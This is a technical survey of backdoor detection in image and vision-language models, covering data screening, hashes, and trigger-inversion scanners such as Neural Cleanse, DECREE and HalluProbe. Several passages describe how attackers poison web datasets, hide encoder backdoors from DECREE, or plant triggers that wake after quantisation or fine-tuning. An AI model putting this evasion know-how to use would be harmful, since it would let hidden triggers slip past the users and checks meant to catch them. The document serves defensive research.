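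The researchers trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored models for each task. To compare two models, they showed both the same clean test images and measured the angle between the two lists of class scores for each image. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these angles over all the images. A suspect's final score is the median of its distances from the clean models in the pool, so one unusual clean model can't determine the score. The threshold is the value that best separates the clean models in the pool from the backdoored ones.

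With ordinary training, this method classified 26 of 28 models correctly on each of two small image datasets, but only 20 on dog breeds and 21 on faces. Guessing would get 14 right on average. When the authority asked for adversarial training, which makes a model resist small changes to its input, the method sometimes classified all 28 correctly. A user who downloads a finished model cannot choose how the publisher trained it, so the results for ordinary training are the relevant ones.

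The method is also less accurate against an attacker who prepares for it. The researchers simulated this by training backdoored models to copy a clean model's outputs on clean images. They then tested the method on a mix of clean, ordinarily backdoored and disguised models. Comparing outputs on test images gave the right answer about 70% of the time, or 74% with a much larger pool of references. Using images generated from the suspect model raised these figures to 84% and 86%. The two-stage attack on SAM 2 includes similar training, so detecting it by comparing its masks with the reference's may be no easier.

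Berta and colleagues estimate that the check takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model. Training 14 copies of SAM 2 from scratch for this purpose is impractical, but a user who suspects only the further training can start from Meta's weights. Further training on DAVIS took Zhang, Sun and colleagues 98 minutes on their server, so 14 clean versions would take about 23 hours. The user would need the publisher's training data and recipe, or close substitutes. Berta and colleagues point out that a service that trained for fewer rounds than it promised would also look suspicious.

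They also found that in many of the backdoored classifiers, the attacked class attracted unrelated images that were not part of the backdoor. This suggests a test that takes less work, in which a user gives a classifier images unrelated to its task and checks whether one class gets most of them. Clean models also had uneven preferences, so the result can only suggest which class to examine.

### Checking without a reference model

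Often the user has no reference because the publisher trained the model on private data and no clean version exists. The user can then only compare the model's score with a fixed pass mark, like the level a\* that Gu and colleagues imagined. For SAM 2 on DAVIS with point prompts, all eight tampered models would pass at a mark of 0.50. At 0.55, the patch-trigger model whose backdoor worked would still pass, but the one whose backdoor failed would not.

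A similar public model can serve as the reference, but the comparison may mislead. If the suspect is a medical version of SAM 2, it will probably beat the original on medical images even if it contains a backdoor. The user would see an improvement, though a clean medical version might have improved more. *DeBackdoor* (2025) addresses the case where a developer has a single model and a few clean images and cannot train another model for comparison. Instead of comparing models, it searches for a trigger that works.

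In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a way to check for backdoors using clean images and no reference model. Their method is for object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around objects. A detector first proposes many candidate boxes, then deletes duplicates and weak ones. Accuracy scores depend mainly on the boxes that remain, but the researchers count the candidates because they found that planting a backdoor shifts the mix of classes among them, even on clean images.

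Let P be the share of each class among the candidates and R its share among the objects in the training data. The method measures the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, R) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ R log(R/M), where M = (P + R)/2

The sums run over the classes. The result is zero when the two class mixes are the same and grows as they differ more. If the training objects were 50% people, 30% cars and 20% bicycles, and the candidates are 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.008. The user rejects the model if the value exceeds a threshold. The check uses the training data's class counts instead of a reference model, so the user needs those counts but not the data itself.

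The method's average accuracy was 97% across 288 detectors, a quarter of them clean. The researchers set each threshold to the value that worked best on the same models, which inflates the accuracy. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was between 0.91 and 1.00. In a test with other attacks and network designs, the mean AUC was 0.87, still better than the two existing detection methods they compared it with.

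The method is sensitive to its settings. For one of the two main detector designs, it worked only with images cropped to single objects. With whole images, its accuracy fell from about 96% to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. On one dataset, raising the minimum confidence for counting a candidate from 0.0005 to 0.001 caused a similar drop. The main experiments also used backdoors that ruined detection across the whole image. A backdoor that affects only one car, or only red cars, would probably shift the mix of candidates less.

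Neither group tested segmentation models. A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a score for each class, so a user could compare the mix of its weaker guesses with the mix of classes in the training data. SAM and SAM 2 assign no classes, so a user without a reference has only the masks and the size and confidence of each one. Neither study shows how a backdoor would change those on clean images.

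## Checking the origin of the weights and the training images

A user who can get the publisher's own file can compare it with a downloaded copy to see whether anybody altered the copy. This comparison takes a minute and is far more reliable than a clean-quality check, but it cannot show that the publisher's model is free of backdoors. People who train their own model also need to check the training images.

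### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same digits, and changing a single weight gives completely different ones. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. The check has three steps:

1. Get the hash from the publisher, through a channel that the supplier of the copy doesn't control.
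2. Compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare all the digits.
3. Keep that exact file, because a later download under the same name may be different.

Comparing hashes is enough to show that a byte-identical mirror, such as Cubert's copy of SAM 3, is faithful. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because converting a model to another file format or storing its weights with fewer digits also changes the hash. In that case, the user can convert the trusted file in the same way and compare the weights layer by layer.

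A hash on the same web page as the file gives little protection, since an intruder who takes over the page can replace both. With a digital signature, the publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The user still has to know which public key belongs to the publisher, because an attacker can validly sign a backdoored model under a name that resembles a famous laboratory's.

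### Why malware scans miss backdoors

Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Malware scanners look for such code, for example a command that starts a program or opens a network connection. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and their dimensions, so loading it runs no code from the file. Scanning files, using safetensors and reading any Python scripts that come with the model are all worthwhile.

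Neither precaution detects a backdoor, because a backdoor consists only of the values of the weights. If an attacker trains SAM 2 further, the resulting model has the same layers and number of weights as Meta's and runs on the same code. A scanner finds nothing harmful because the file contains no harmful instructions.

### Third-party models and poisoned originals

A hash or signature for a specialist's version of SAM 2 shows only that the file is the one the specialist published, and there is no trusted copy of that version to compare it with. The user can still compare its weights with Meta's to see which layers the specialist changed. If the specialist claims to have trained only the mask decoder, the encoder's weights should match Meta's exactly. The SAM 2 attack by Zhang, Sun and colleagues hardly worked when they altered only the decoder, so an unchanged encoder makes that attack very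 unlikely, though another attack might not need to alter the encoder.

The publisher's original may also contain a backdoor, if someone poisoned its training images. Many large image collections are lists of web links, and the images behind the links can change. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of such a collection for $10 by buying expired web domains. It also reports that this share was enough to plant a backdoor with an ASR of 100% in a CLIP-type model, which learns to match images with captions.

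The maker of an image collection can also publish a hash for each image, so that anyone who downloads the collection can discard images that no longer match. This check catches replacements made after the maker listed the images, but not images that were already poisoned. It also discards harmless images that a website has resized.

### Screening labelled images

Someone who trains or fine-tunes a model can search the training images for poison. Most methods begin by training a model on the suspect images, because poisoned and clean images differ more clearly in a trained model's embeddings than in their pixels.

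Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers within each class:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect images.
2. For each class, take the embeddings of its images from one of the last layers and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction v along which these embeddings vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((embedding − mean) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores from every class and train a new classifier on the rest. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the user expects.

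Suppose a class has 95 clean images that all lie at 0 along v and 5 poisoned images that lie at 10. The mean is 0.5, so each clean image scores 0.25 and each poisoned one 90.25. Real embeddings are more spread out, and the paper proves a condition under which the method works anyway:

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The left side is the squared distance between the two groups' means, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The formula requires the means to be about 11σ apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 77σ apart if 0.1% is. The method can work with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why a few poisoned images are harder to find than many.

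The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes. In one test, 500 poisoned pictures of aeroplanes carried the label "bird", and the ASR was 89.8%. The method removed all but 7 of them, and the retrained classifier had an ASR of 1.5%, close to the 1.2% of a clean model. With 250 poisoned pictures, the method missed 57, but the ASR fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Because the user doesn't know which class is poisoned, the method removed 750 images from every class in the first test, about 15% of the training set. Clean accuracy still stayed between 92% and 93%.

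Spectral signatures need class labels and a rough upper limit on the number of poisoned images. They fail when the poisoned images' embeddings resemble those of the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested such a case and made detection easier by revealing which class contained the poison. The defence flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones, but it found none of the poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested.

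*Anti-Backdoor Learning*, or ABL (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), uses the speed of learning to identify poisoned images. Its experiments covered nine attacks, and in every case the classifier's loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. This makes sense because one simple pattern predicts the label of every poisoned image, while clean images of a dog or a ship vary a great deal.

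ABL widens this gap on purpose. For the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, it minimises

sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on an image. If the loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. If it is below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Clean images therefore hover around 0.5, while the model learns many of the poisoned ones so fast that their loss drops well below it. ABL then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes it trains normally on the other 99% and raises the loss on the 1%, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class. A small sample is enough because all the poisoned images share this link.

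With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL reduced the average ASR over ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy was 84.8%, slightly above the undefended models' 83.6%. When the data contained no poison, ABL lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on traffic signs and 1.6 on a subset of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A user who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned has to accept this loss.

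ABL is weaker against triggers that blend into the whole picture. It left an ASR of 16% to 25% against one such attack, depending on the dataset, and 30% against the attack it handled worst on CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures also did poorly on whole-image triggers. When Li and colleagues compared ways of picking out the suspicious 1%, spectral signatures did well on two attacks with localised triggers and poorly on four others. Both methods also assume one label per image, so neither can be used for segmentation, where every pixel has a label, without changes.

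### Screening unlabelled images

Many encoders learn without labels, for example through contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to two crops of the same picture and different embeddings to crops of different pictures. An attacker can paste a trigger onto training images of a target class so that the encoder associates the trigger with that class. Any classifier later built on the encoder can inherit this association.

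PatchSearch, by Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, finds such triggers by trying them out:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect images and sort their embeddings into 1,000 clusters.
2. For a given image, find the small square that contributes most to its place in its cluster. A tool called Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of an image affects an output, does this.
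3. Paste the square onto 1,000 other images and count how many of them move to the first image's cluster. A real trigger should move many.
4. Do this for two random images per cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest counts, and repeat until no clusters remain.
5. Train a small classifier to recognise the 20 highest-scoring squares, and remove every image in which it finds one.

PatchSearch repeatedly drops clusters of images, so it scores far fewer of them. On ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes, it scored only about 8,000.

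Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, argue that Grad-CAM often highlights the wrong place. In the second step, their method, PoisonCAM, instead blanks out a square at 256 random positions in the image and checks each time whether the image moves to another cluster. Hiding the trigger should move a poisoned image back to the cluster where it naturally belongs, whereas hiding background should change little. The method adds up the results for each region and takes the most influential square as the suspected trigger.

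The two papers report very different results for PatchSearch. Both used the same type of encoder, trained on ImageNet-100 with 0.5% of the images (about 650) poisoned. Recall and precision are calculated over images, so recall is the share of poisoned images that the method removed.

| Method and who tested it | Top 20 correct | Recall | Precision | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, Tejankar and colleagues | 96.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 |
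| PatchSearch, Qian and colleagues | 10% | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,808 |
| PoisonCAM, Qian and colleagues | 95% | 98.7% | 49.3% | 1,571 |

Part of the gap in the top-20 column may come from what each team counted. Tejankar and colleagues counted poisoned images and averaged over ten target classes. Qian and colleagues counted squares that contained the trigger, and their figures of 10% and 95% come from one target class, a breed of dog. But the two papers also report different recall and precision, which they define in the same way. Qian and colleagues used the official PatchSearch code with an encoder they had trained themselves, so the cause may be a difference in the encoder or the settings. If the original figures are right, PoisonCAM hardly improves on PatchSearch, since its recall and precision are almost the same. A user can check the result by looking at the 20 squares, because a real patch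 trigger should appear in them repeatedly.

The papers also report different losses of clean accuracy from filtering. Tejankar and colleagues found that retraining on the filtered images cut the ASR from 34.5% to 0.8% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 70.2%. In tests by Qian and colleagues, PatchSearch removed so many clean images that accuracy fell from 69.3% to 66.9%, and left an ASR of 4.8%. PoisonCAM left an ASR of 0.7% and an accuracy of 69.7%. On a dataset without poison, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, or 5%, with a small loss of accuracy.

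Both methods look for a small patch, so they should miss a trigger spread over the whole image. They also need an encoder that has learned the backdoor well. In one PatchSearch experiment, a small encoder had an ASR of only 14.2%, which was too low for the search to work, so the researchers had to find the poison with a different encoder that was easier to attack. Searching with one encoder and training another on the cleaned images is a sensible approach in general.

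Another defence that takes little extra compute is to train on mixed images, made by pasting a random piece of one image into another. In the experiment with an ASR of 34.5%, this alone reduced the ASR to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Together with PatchSearch, it reduced the ASR to 0.4%.

The training method also matters. SAM's image encoder started out as a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Tejankar and colleagues poisoned such an encoder and trained it further on a few clean labelled images, and it sent only about 2% of triggered images to the target class. A contrastive encoder, which learns by comparing crops, sent about 14%, though the 2% is an average over four target classes and the 14% over ten. This is mildly reassuring about SAM's first stage of training, but not about its later training on masks.

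### Searching by density

Poisoned images tend to have similar embeddings because they share a trigger. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to find them during contrastive training, so the user doesn't have to finish training a backdoored model first.

After each pass through the data, DIFT measures the distance from every embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour. It treats the images with the shortest distances, which lie in the densest regions, as suspects. Some clean images also lie in dense regions, so DIFT compares the suspects with ten trusted images from each class. A clean image should be close to the trusted images of some class, while a poisoned one should be far from all of them. DIFT keeps the suspects that it flags in successive passes until the list stabilises, then adds other images that resemble them. It then briefly trains the encoder to push the embeddings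 of the poisoned images apart, and resumes training without those images.

The main tests poisoned 1% of each dataset with a trigger hidden in the images' frequencies and used three contrastive training methods. The table gives the range across the three methods.

| Dataset | ASR without DIFT | ASR with DIFT | Loss of clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.8–99.0% | 1.5–2.5% | 0.1–2.0 |
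| CIFAR-100 | 95.9–96.2% | 0.0–0.7% | 0.7–1.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1–67.1% | 3.6–5.3% | 3.3–4.4 |

The step that pushes the embeddings apart is essential. Without it, the ASR in one CIFAR-10 test stayed at 86.4%, even though DIFT had already found the poisoned images. On ImageNet-100, the hardest of the three datasets, DIFT reduced accuracy by nearly a tenth of its original value, which was only about 50%. Zhu and colleagues had also shrunk the ImageNet-100 images to 64 by 64 pixels, while SAM takes images of 1,024 by 1,024.

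Good results on small images may not carry over to larger ones. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested DeDe, an existing detector that tries to rebuild each image from its embedding and flags those that come out wrong. Against their attack, its AUC was 0.87 on CIFAR-10 but 0.58 on ImageNet-100, which is not much better than chance.

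For CLIP models, Huang and colleagues look for the opposite of what DIFT looks for, namely embeddings in unusually empty surroundings. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data, take random batches of 2,048 images with their captions, and compare each image with its k nearest neighbours in the batch. One of their scores is

SLOF(q) = average over the k neighbours o of [ d_k(q) / d_k(o) ]

where d_k is the distance from a point to its own k-th nearest neighbour. If an image's 16th neighbour is 0.9 away, and the 16th neighbours of the points around it are all 0.3 away, its score is 3. An ordinary image scores about 1.

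DIFT and this method can both be right because the result depends on how many poisoned images are in the comparison. If 0.01% of the images are poisoned, a batch of 2,048 usually contains none or one, and that image's nearest neighbours are distant clean images. DIFT compares images across the whole dataset, where 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so a poisoned image's neighbours are mostly other poisoned ones. Huang and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation: when they poisoned 10% of the data, the AUC of the score above dropped from nearly 1 to 0.63 with k = 16, and returned to nearly 1 with k = 256. Users who don't know how much poison to expect should therefore try several values of k.

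They tested the method on the 2.3 million captioned web images from CC3M that they could still download. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, an older design, the AUC was at least 0.97 against all ten attacks. With a vision transformer, the type of network that SAM's encoder uses, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. The lowest value came from an attack that adds the trigger only to images whose captions already mention the target, so that no caption is wrong. The researchers suggest using ResNet-50 to find the poisoned examples and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. Looking for fast learning, as ABL does, worked badly on CLIP, with an AUC between 0.28 and 0.64 for ResNet-50.

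Even an excellent AUC leaves many false alarms when poison is rare. For a simple patch trigger, catching 95% of the poisoned images meant flagging 0.25% of the clean ones. If 230 of 2.3 million images are poisoned, that means flagging about 5,750 clean images to catch 219 poisoned ones. The researchers removed the 10% of images with the highest scores and trained again from scratch. The ASR dropped below 1% for seven of nine attacks, but remained at 9.6% for a photo-filter trigger and 15% for three triggers with different targets. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most one point, but these models were only about 17% accurate, so the loss for a strong model is uncertain. The search took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, after about 100 processor-hours to train the first model.

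### A trigger that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran their method on CC3M without adding poisoned data. The most suspicious images included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", with captions that still described the original pictures. This probably explains why removing a tenth of the collection did so little harm. They also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which made up about 0.03% of the data.

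They suspected that the cake had become a trigger by accident. To test this, they used trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that makes a model match any picture with the cake caption, on their own model and on a ResNet-50 released by the OpenCLIP project. When they pasted the patterns onto ImageNet test photographs, the attack success rate was 92.4% for their model and 98.9% for OpenCLIP's.

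A strong pattern alone doesn't prove that the training images caused the behaviour, because a similar search can find adversarial patterns in clean models. The researchers therefore ran the same search for an unrelated caption, "a photo of great white shark", and got ASRs of only 45.4% and 13.1% in two attempts. But the cake search had an advantage because it started from a picture of one of the cakes, while the shark search started from random pixels. The 798 pictures were also counted in CC3M, whereas OpenCLIP's model was trained on the larger CC12M. There is good evidence that the released model responds strongly to cake-like patterns, and repeated training images are a plausible but unproven explanation.

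If the explanation is right, a model can have something very like a backdoor without an attacker. Its file would match the publisher's hash, carry a valid signature and pass a malware scan. The publisher might not know about the behaviour, and anybody who discovered it could exploit it. Counting repeated captions is simpler than checking density and would also have flagged this case, by finding 798 copies of the same sentence.

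## Searching a model's weights for a hidden trigger

In trigger inversion, a user who has the model's weights searches for a small change to the input that makes the model misbehave on almost any image. The search requires only a few clean images and no knowledge of the attack. It can succeed only if the trigger has roughly the form that the scanner assumes and the backdoor is active during the scan.

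### Neural Cleanse: one search per class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known early version of this search, for image classifiers. Making a clean classifier label every image "bird" should take a large change to the images, but a small patch is enough if an attacker has planted a trigger for "bird". Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest such patch for each class and checks whether one is abnormally small.

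A patch has two parts, a pattern t (the colours) and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how much of the pixel the pattern replaces. Applying the patch to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × t

For each class y, the search adjusts m and t to minimise

average of ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ × ‖m‖₁

The first term is the classifier's ordinary loss with y as the target label, so it is small when the patch makes the classifier label most images y. ‖m‖₁, the sum of the mask values, measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

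The outlier rule then compares the patch sizes:

1. Find the median of the sizes.
2. Find each size's distance from that median. The median of these distances is the MAD (median absolute deviation).
3. Compute the anomaly index, |smallest size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD). For normally distributed data, the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation.
4. Flag the model if the index is above 2.

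Suppose a classifier with ten classes has patch sizes of 20, 88, 92, 95, 98, 100, 101, 104, 107 and 110. The median is 99 and the MAD is 6, so the index for the smallest patch is 79 / (1.4826 × 6) = 8.9. The rule flags the model and identifies the first class as the target. If the smallest patch were 80 instead of 20, the median and MAD would be the same and the index would be 19 / (1.4826 × 6) = 2.1. The rule would still flag the model, although this patch is only about a fifth smaller than the median.

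*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes a model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, which misreads the threshold. The 95% is the share of normally distributed values within two standard deviations of the middle, and Neural Cleanse picks out the most extreme of several values. If ten clean classes had independent, normally distributed patch sizes, the chance that at least one lay more than two standard deviations below the middle would be 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. Real patch sizes may not be normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that false alarms are to be expected.

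*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a search on CIFAR-10 that produced a pattern resembling an actual aeroplane, which made the classifier predict "aeroplane" although that class had no backdoor. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a patch trigger of the kind Neural Cleanse was designed to find. The paper proposes repairing a copy of the model and using the copy to guide the search. Presumably this helps because an aeroplane pattern changes the prediction of both models, while a planted trigger should work only on the unrepaired one.

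ABS, another scanner from 2019, raises the activity of individual neurons while the model processes clean images, and looks for neurons that push the output towards one class. It then searches for a trigger that activates these neurons, and flags the model if the trigger makes it output that class for most images.

Both methods become slow when a model detects many objects in each picture. A backdoor may affect only cars and turn them only into road, so the scanner has to consider pairs of victim and target classes. The 19 classes of Cityscapes give 342 pairs, and 80 classes give 6,320. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average to scan one object detector, while the programme allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner built for detectors,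 took a few hundred seconds. It uses a few clean images to pick the most suspicious pairs and searches only those. It also restricts the patch to polygon shapes, because a search that can't reproduce the trigger's form misses the backdoor. Segment Cleanse adapts Neural Cleanse to models that label every pixel.

### Why encoders need a different search

An encoder has no classes to search. A user could train a classifier on top of it and scan the classifier, but the result depends on which classes the classifier has. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, planted a backdoor in an encoder so that triggered images got the embedding of a picture of the digit one. They then trained three classifiers on top of the encoder and scanned each.

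| Classifier built on the backdoored encoder | Neural Cleanse index (flag above 2) | ABS score (flag above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| House-number digits, including "one" | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners found the backdoor only when the classifier's classes included the attacker's target, and a user has no way of knowing that target. Each classifier also took 15 to 60 minutes to train. Some encoders have no classifier on top. CLIP, for example, can label an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of captions.

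Feng and colleagues' own scanner, DECREE, uses the fact that a typical encoder backdoor gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding. They measured this with the average cosine similarity among 1,024 random images. In a clean encoder it was 0.22, and adding the trigger raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99. DECREE therefore replaces "the smallest patch that sends every image to class y" with "the smallest patch that makes different images look alike to the encoder":

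minimise ‖m‖₁, subject to (1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q)) > 0.99

E is the encoder, and the sums run over all pairs in a batch of N patched images. As before, m is the share of each pixel that the patch replaces. The paper instead defines its mask as the share that the patch leaves unchanged and then minimises it, which taken literally would favour the largest patch.

The decision score, PL¹, divides the size of the patch by the largest value that the same norm can take for an input image:

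PL¹ = ‖m‖₁ / ‖x_max‖₁

DECREE flags an encoder as probably backdoored if its score is below 0.1. For 32 × 32 colour images, the score is the patch size divided by 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so a patch of size 114 scores 0.037, which is below the threshold.

### How well DECREE works

Feng and colleagues tested 444 encoders, of which 111 were clean. They used the same threshold for all of them.

| Encoders | Clean ones flagged | Backdoored ones missed |
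|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 2 of 75 | 0 of 225 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
| CLIP, target is an image | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
| CLIP, target is a caption | 0 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

DECREE's AUC over all 444 encoders was 0.998. A scan of a CIFAR-10 encoder took about 16 to 20 seconds, because DECREE searches for one patch instead of one per class. DECREE also worked with images from a different dataset than the encoder's own, and its score was almost the same with 50 images as with 1,000.

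The table shows no false alarms among 12 large clean encoders, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 22%. The backdoored encoders were also favourable cases for detection, because nearly all the triggers were small squares and encoders with image targets were included only if the ASR was at least 99%.

Outside these conditions, DECREE missed backdoors. It gave a score of 0.23 to an encoder whose trigger was spread over the whole image, and a similar score to one whose backdoor worked less than 10% of the time. The second miss matters less because that backdoor would rarely work. The three misses in the table came from attacks that aimed at several captions at once, so the triggered images were less tightly clustered. Feng and colleagues also designed an attack that evaded DECREE, but its ASR fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. They concluded that an attacker would struggle to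 make a backdoor both reliable and hard to detect.

That conclusion has not held up. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, planted backdoors in two large encoders, one from the CLIP family and one called EVA. Both are used in vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. With the backdoored encoders, these models described triggered images as the attacker's chosen picture at least 98% of the time. DECREE's scores were 0.220 for CLIP and 0.498 for EVA, close to those of clean encoders. The attack trains the encoder to react only to its exact trigger, so that other small changes don't make embeddings cluster. When Liu and Zhang left out this step, a small change found by DECREE's search made the embeddings cluster tightly, but when they included it, the same kind of search had little effect. The trigger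 is also faint noise over the whole image, which DECREE was not designed to find, but the comparison indicates that the extra training step is what hides the backdoor.

Liu and Zhang also ran the older BadEncoder attack on EVA and CLIP, and DECREE flagged both encoders. It successfully detected a working backdoor in EVA, where the attack success rate was about 99%. On CLIP the rate was between 0% and 4%, and the attack had badly damaged the encoder's normal performance, so DECREE had flagged a broken encoder that a clean-quality check would also have rejected.

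None of these tests included SAM. Its encoder produces a grid of embeddings, one for each region of the image, so a user would have to decide whether to compare whole grids or single regions. The two-stage attack on SAM 2 pulls the embeddings of all triggered frames towards one fixed embedding, which is the kind of clustering DECREE is designed to detect. A DECREE-style search of the SAM 2 encoder is therefore worth trying, but the user would first need to check the 0.1 threshold on clean copies.

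### Scanning vision-language models

Vision-language models pose a different problem because they output free text, so the attacker's target could be any word. CLIP-Inspector (2026) still uses trigger inversion. It scans CLIP models that a user has adapted by prompt tuning, and it searches for the trigger with images unlike those the model was adapted for.

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, do not search for a trigger at all. They start from the tendency of vision-language models to hallucinate, that is, to mention things that aren't in the image. If an attacker has trained a model to write "dog" whenever the trigger appears, the model may become too ready to write "dog" in general. Clear images normally hide this bias. HalluProbe weakens the image until the bias shows:

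1. Take 100 clean images and add heavy noise to a copy of each.
2. Have the model describe each image, choosing every word by the score (1 + λ) × s_noisy − λ × s_clear, where s_noisy and s_clear are the word's scores given the noisy and the clear image, and λ is 1. This favours words that the image itself doesn't support.
3. Have the model describe the image again with a method that suppresses hallucination, and keep only the words that appear in the first description and not in the second.
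4. Pool these words over all the images and subtract the share of the second most common word from the share of the most common. Flag the model if the difference is above 0.023.

Suppose that for a picture of a skier, "dog" scores 3 with the noisy image and 1 with the clear one, while "skier" scores 2 and 6. The combined scores are 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 for "dog" and 2 × 2 − 6 = −2 for "skier", so the model writes about a dog. If "dog" makes up 30 of 400 pooled words and the next most common word makes up 10, the difference between their shares is 0.05 and HalluProbe flags the model. A clean model also hallucinates, but its invented words vary from image to image.

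Guo and colleagues tested three open models against six attacks. For each model, they used 24 clean versions, plus 24 backdoored versions for each attack. They also adapted Neural Cleanse to these models for comparison.

| Model | Clean versions flagged: HalluProbe | Clean versions flagged: Neural Cleanse | Backdoored versions caught: HalluProbe | Backdoored versions caught: Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
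| InternVL2.5 | 2 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 134 of 144 | 79 of 144 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 132 of 144 | 66 of 144 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 139 of 144 | 70 of 144 |

Neural Cleanse caught 70 of 72 backdoors with simple patch triggers, but only 18 of 72 with a trigger that shifts the colours of the whole picture. HalluProbe's worst result was 61 of 72, on the colour-shifting trigger. HalluProbe is less sensitive to the trigger's form because it does not reconstruct the trigger.

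Across all three models, HalluProbe flagged 94% of the backdoored versions and 7% of the clean ones. If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, as in the earlier illustration for clean-quality checks, a flagged model has only about a 12% chance of having one. A model that passes has about a 0.07% chance, compared with 0.7% after passing a clean-quality check, so passing this scan is much stronger evidence that a model has no backdoor. These figures hold only for attacks like the six in the test.

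HalluProbe needs access to the model's word scores, so it can't be used through an ordinary chat interface. The user also needs some models with known backdoors to set the threshold. Guo and colleagues set it on separate versions of LLaVA-NeXT and used the same threshold for all three models. The best threshold for each combination of model and attack was between 0.018 and 0.027. Scanning LLaVA-NeXT took about 32 minutes. Guo and colleagues did not test clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct descriptions. HalluProbe would probably miss a backdoor that is only in the image encoder, like Liu and Zhang's, because the method relies on a bias towards certain words. It doesn't apply to SAM, which produces masks and no text.

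### Backdoors that are inactive during the scan

Trigger inversion can't find a trigger that doesn't yet work. Several recent attacks plant a backdoor that stays inactive in the downloaded file and becomes active after an ordinary step in using the model. In an early example, *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), that step is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs faster. The full-precision model had a Neural Cleanse index below 2 whenever the scanner gave stable results, but the backdoor worked once the model was quantised.

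Three papers from 2026 use other steps. Their results on image classification were:

| Study | What activates the backdoor | ASR while inactive | ASR once active | When the researchers ran the scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues | the user's own fine-tuning | below 1% | above 99% | while inactive |
| Zou and colleagues | processing many images at once | 3–9% | 76–87% | while inactive |
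| Yang and colleagues | a border of pixels that the user learns | 0.1% | 98–99% | once active |

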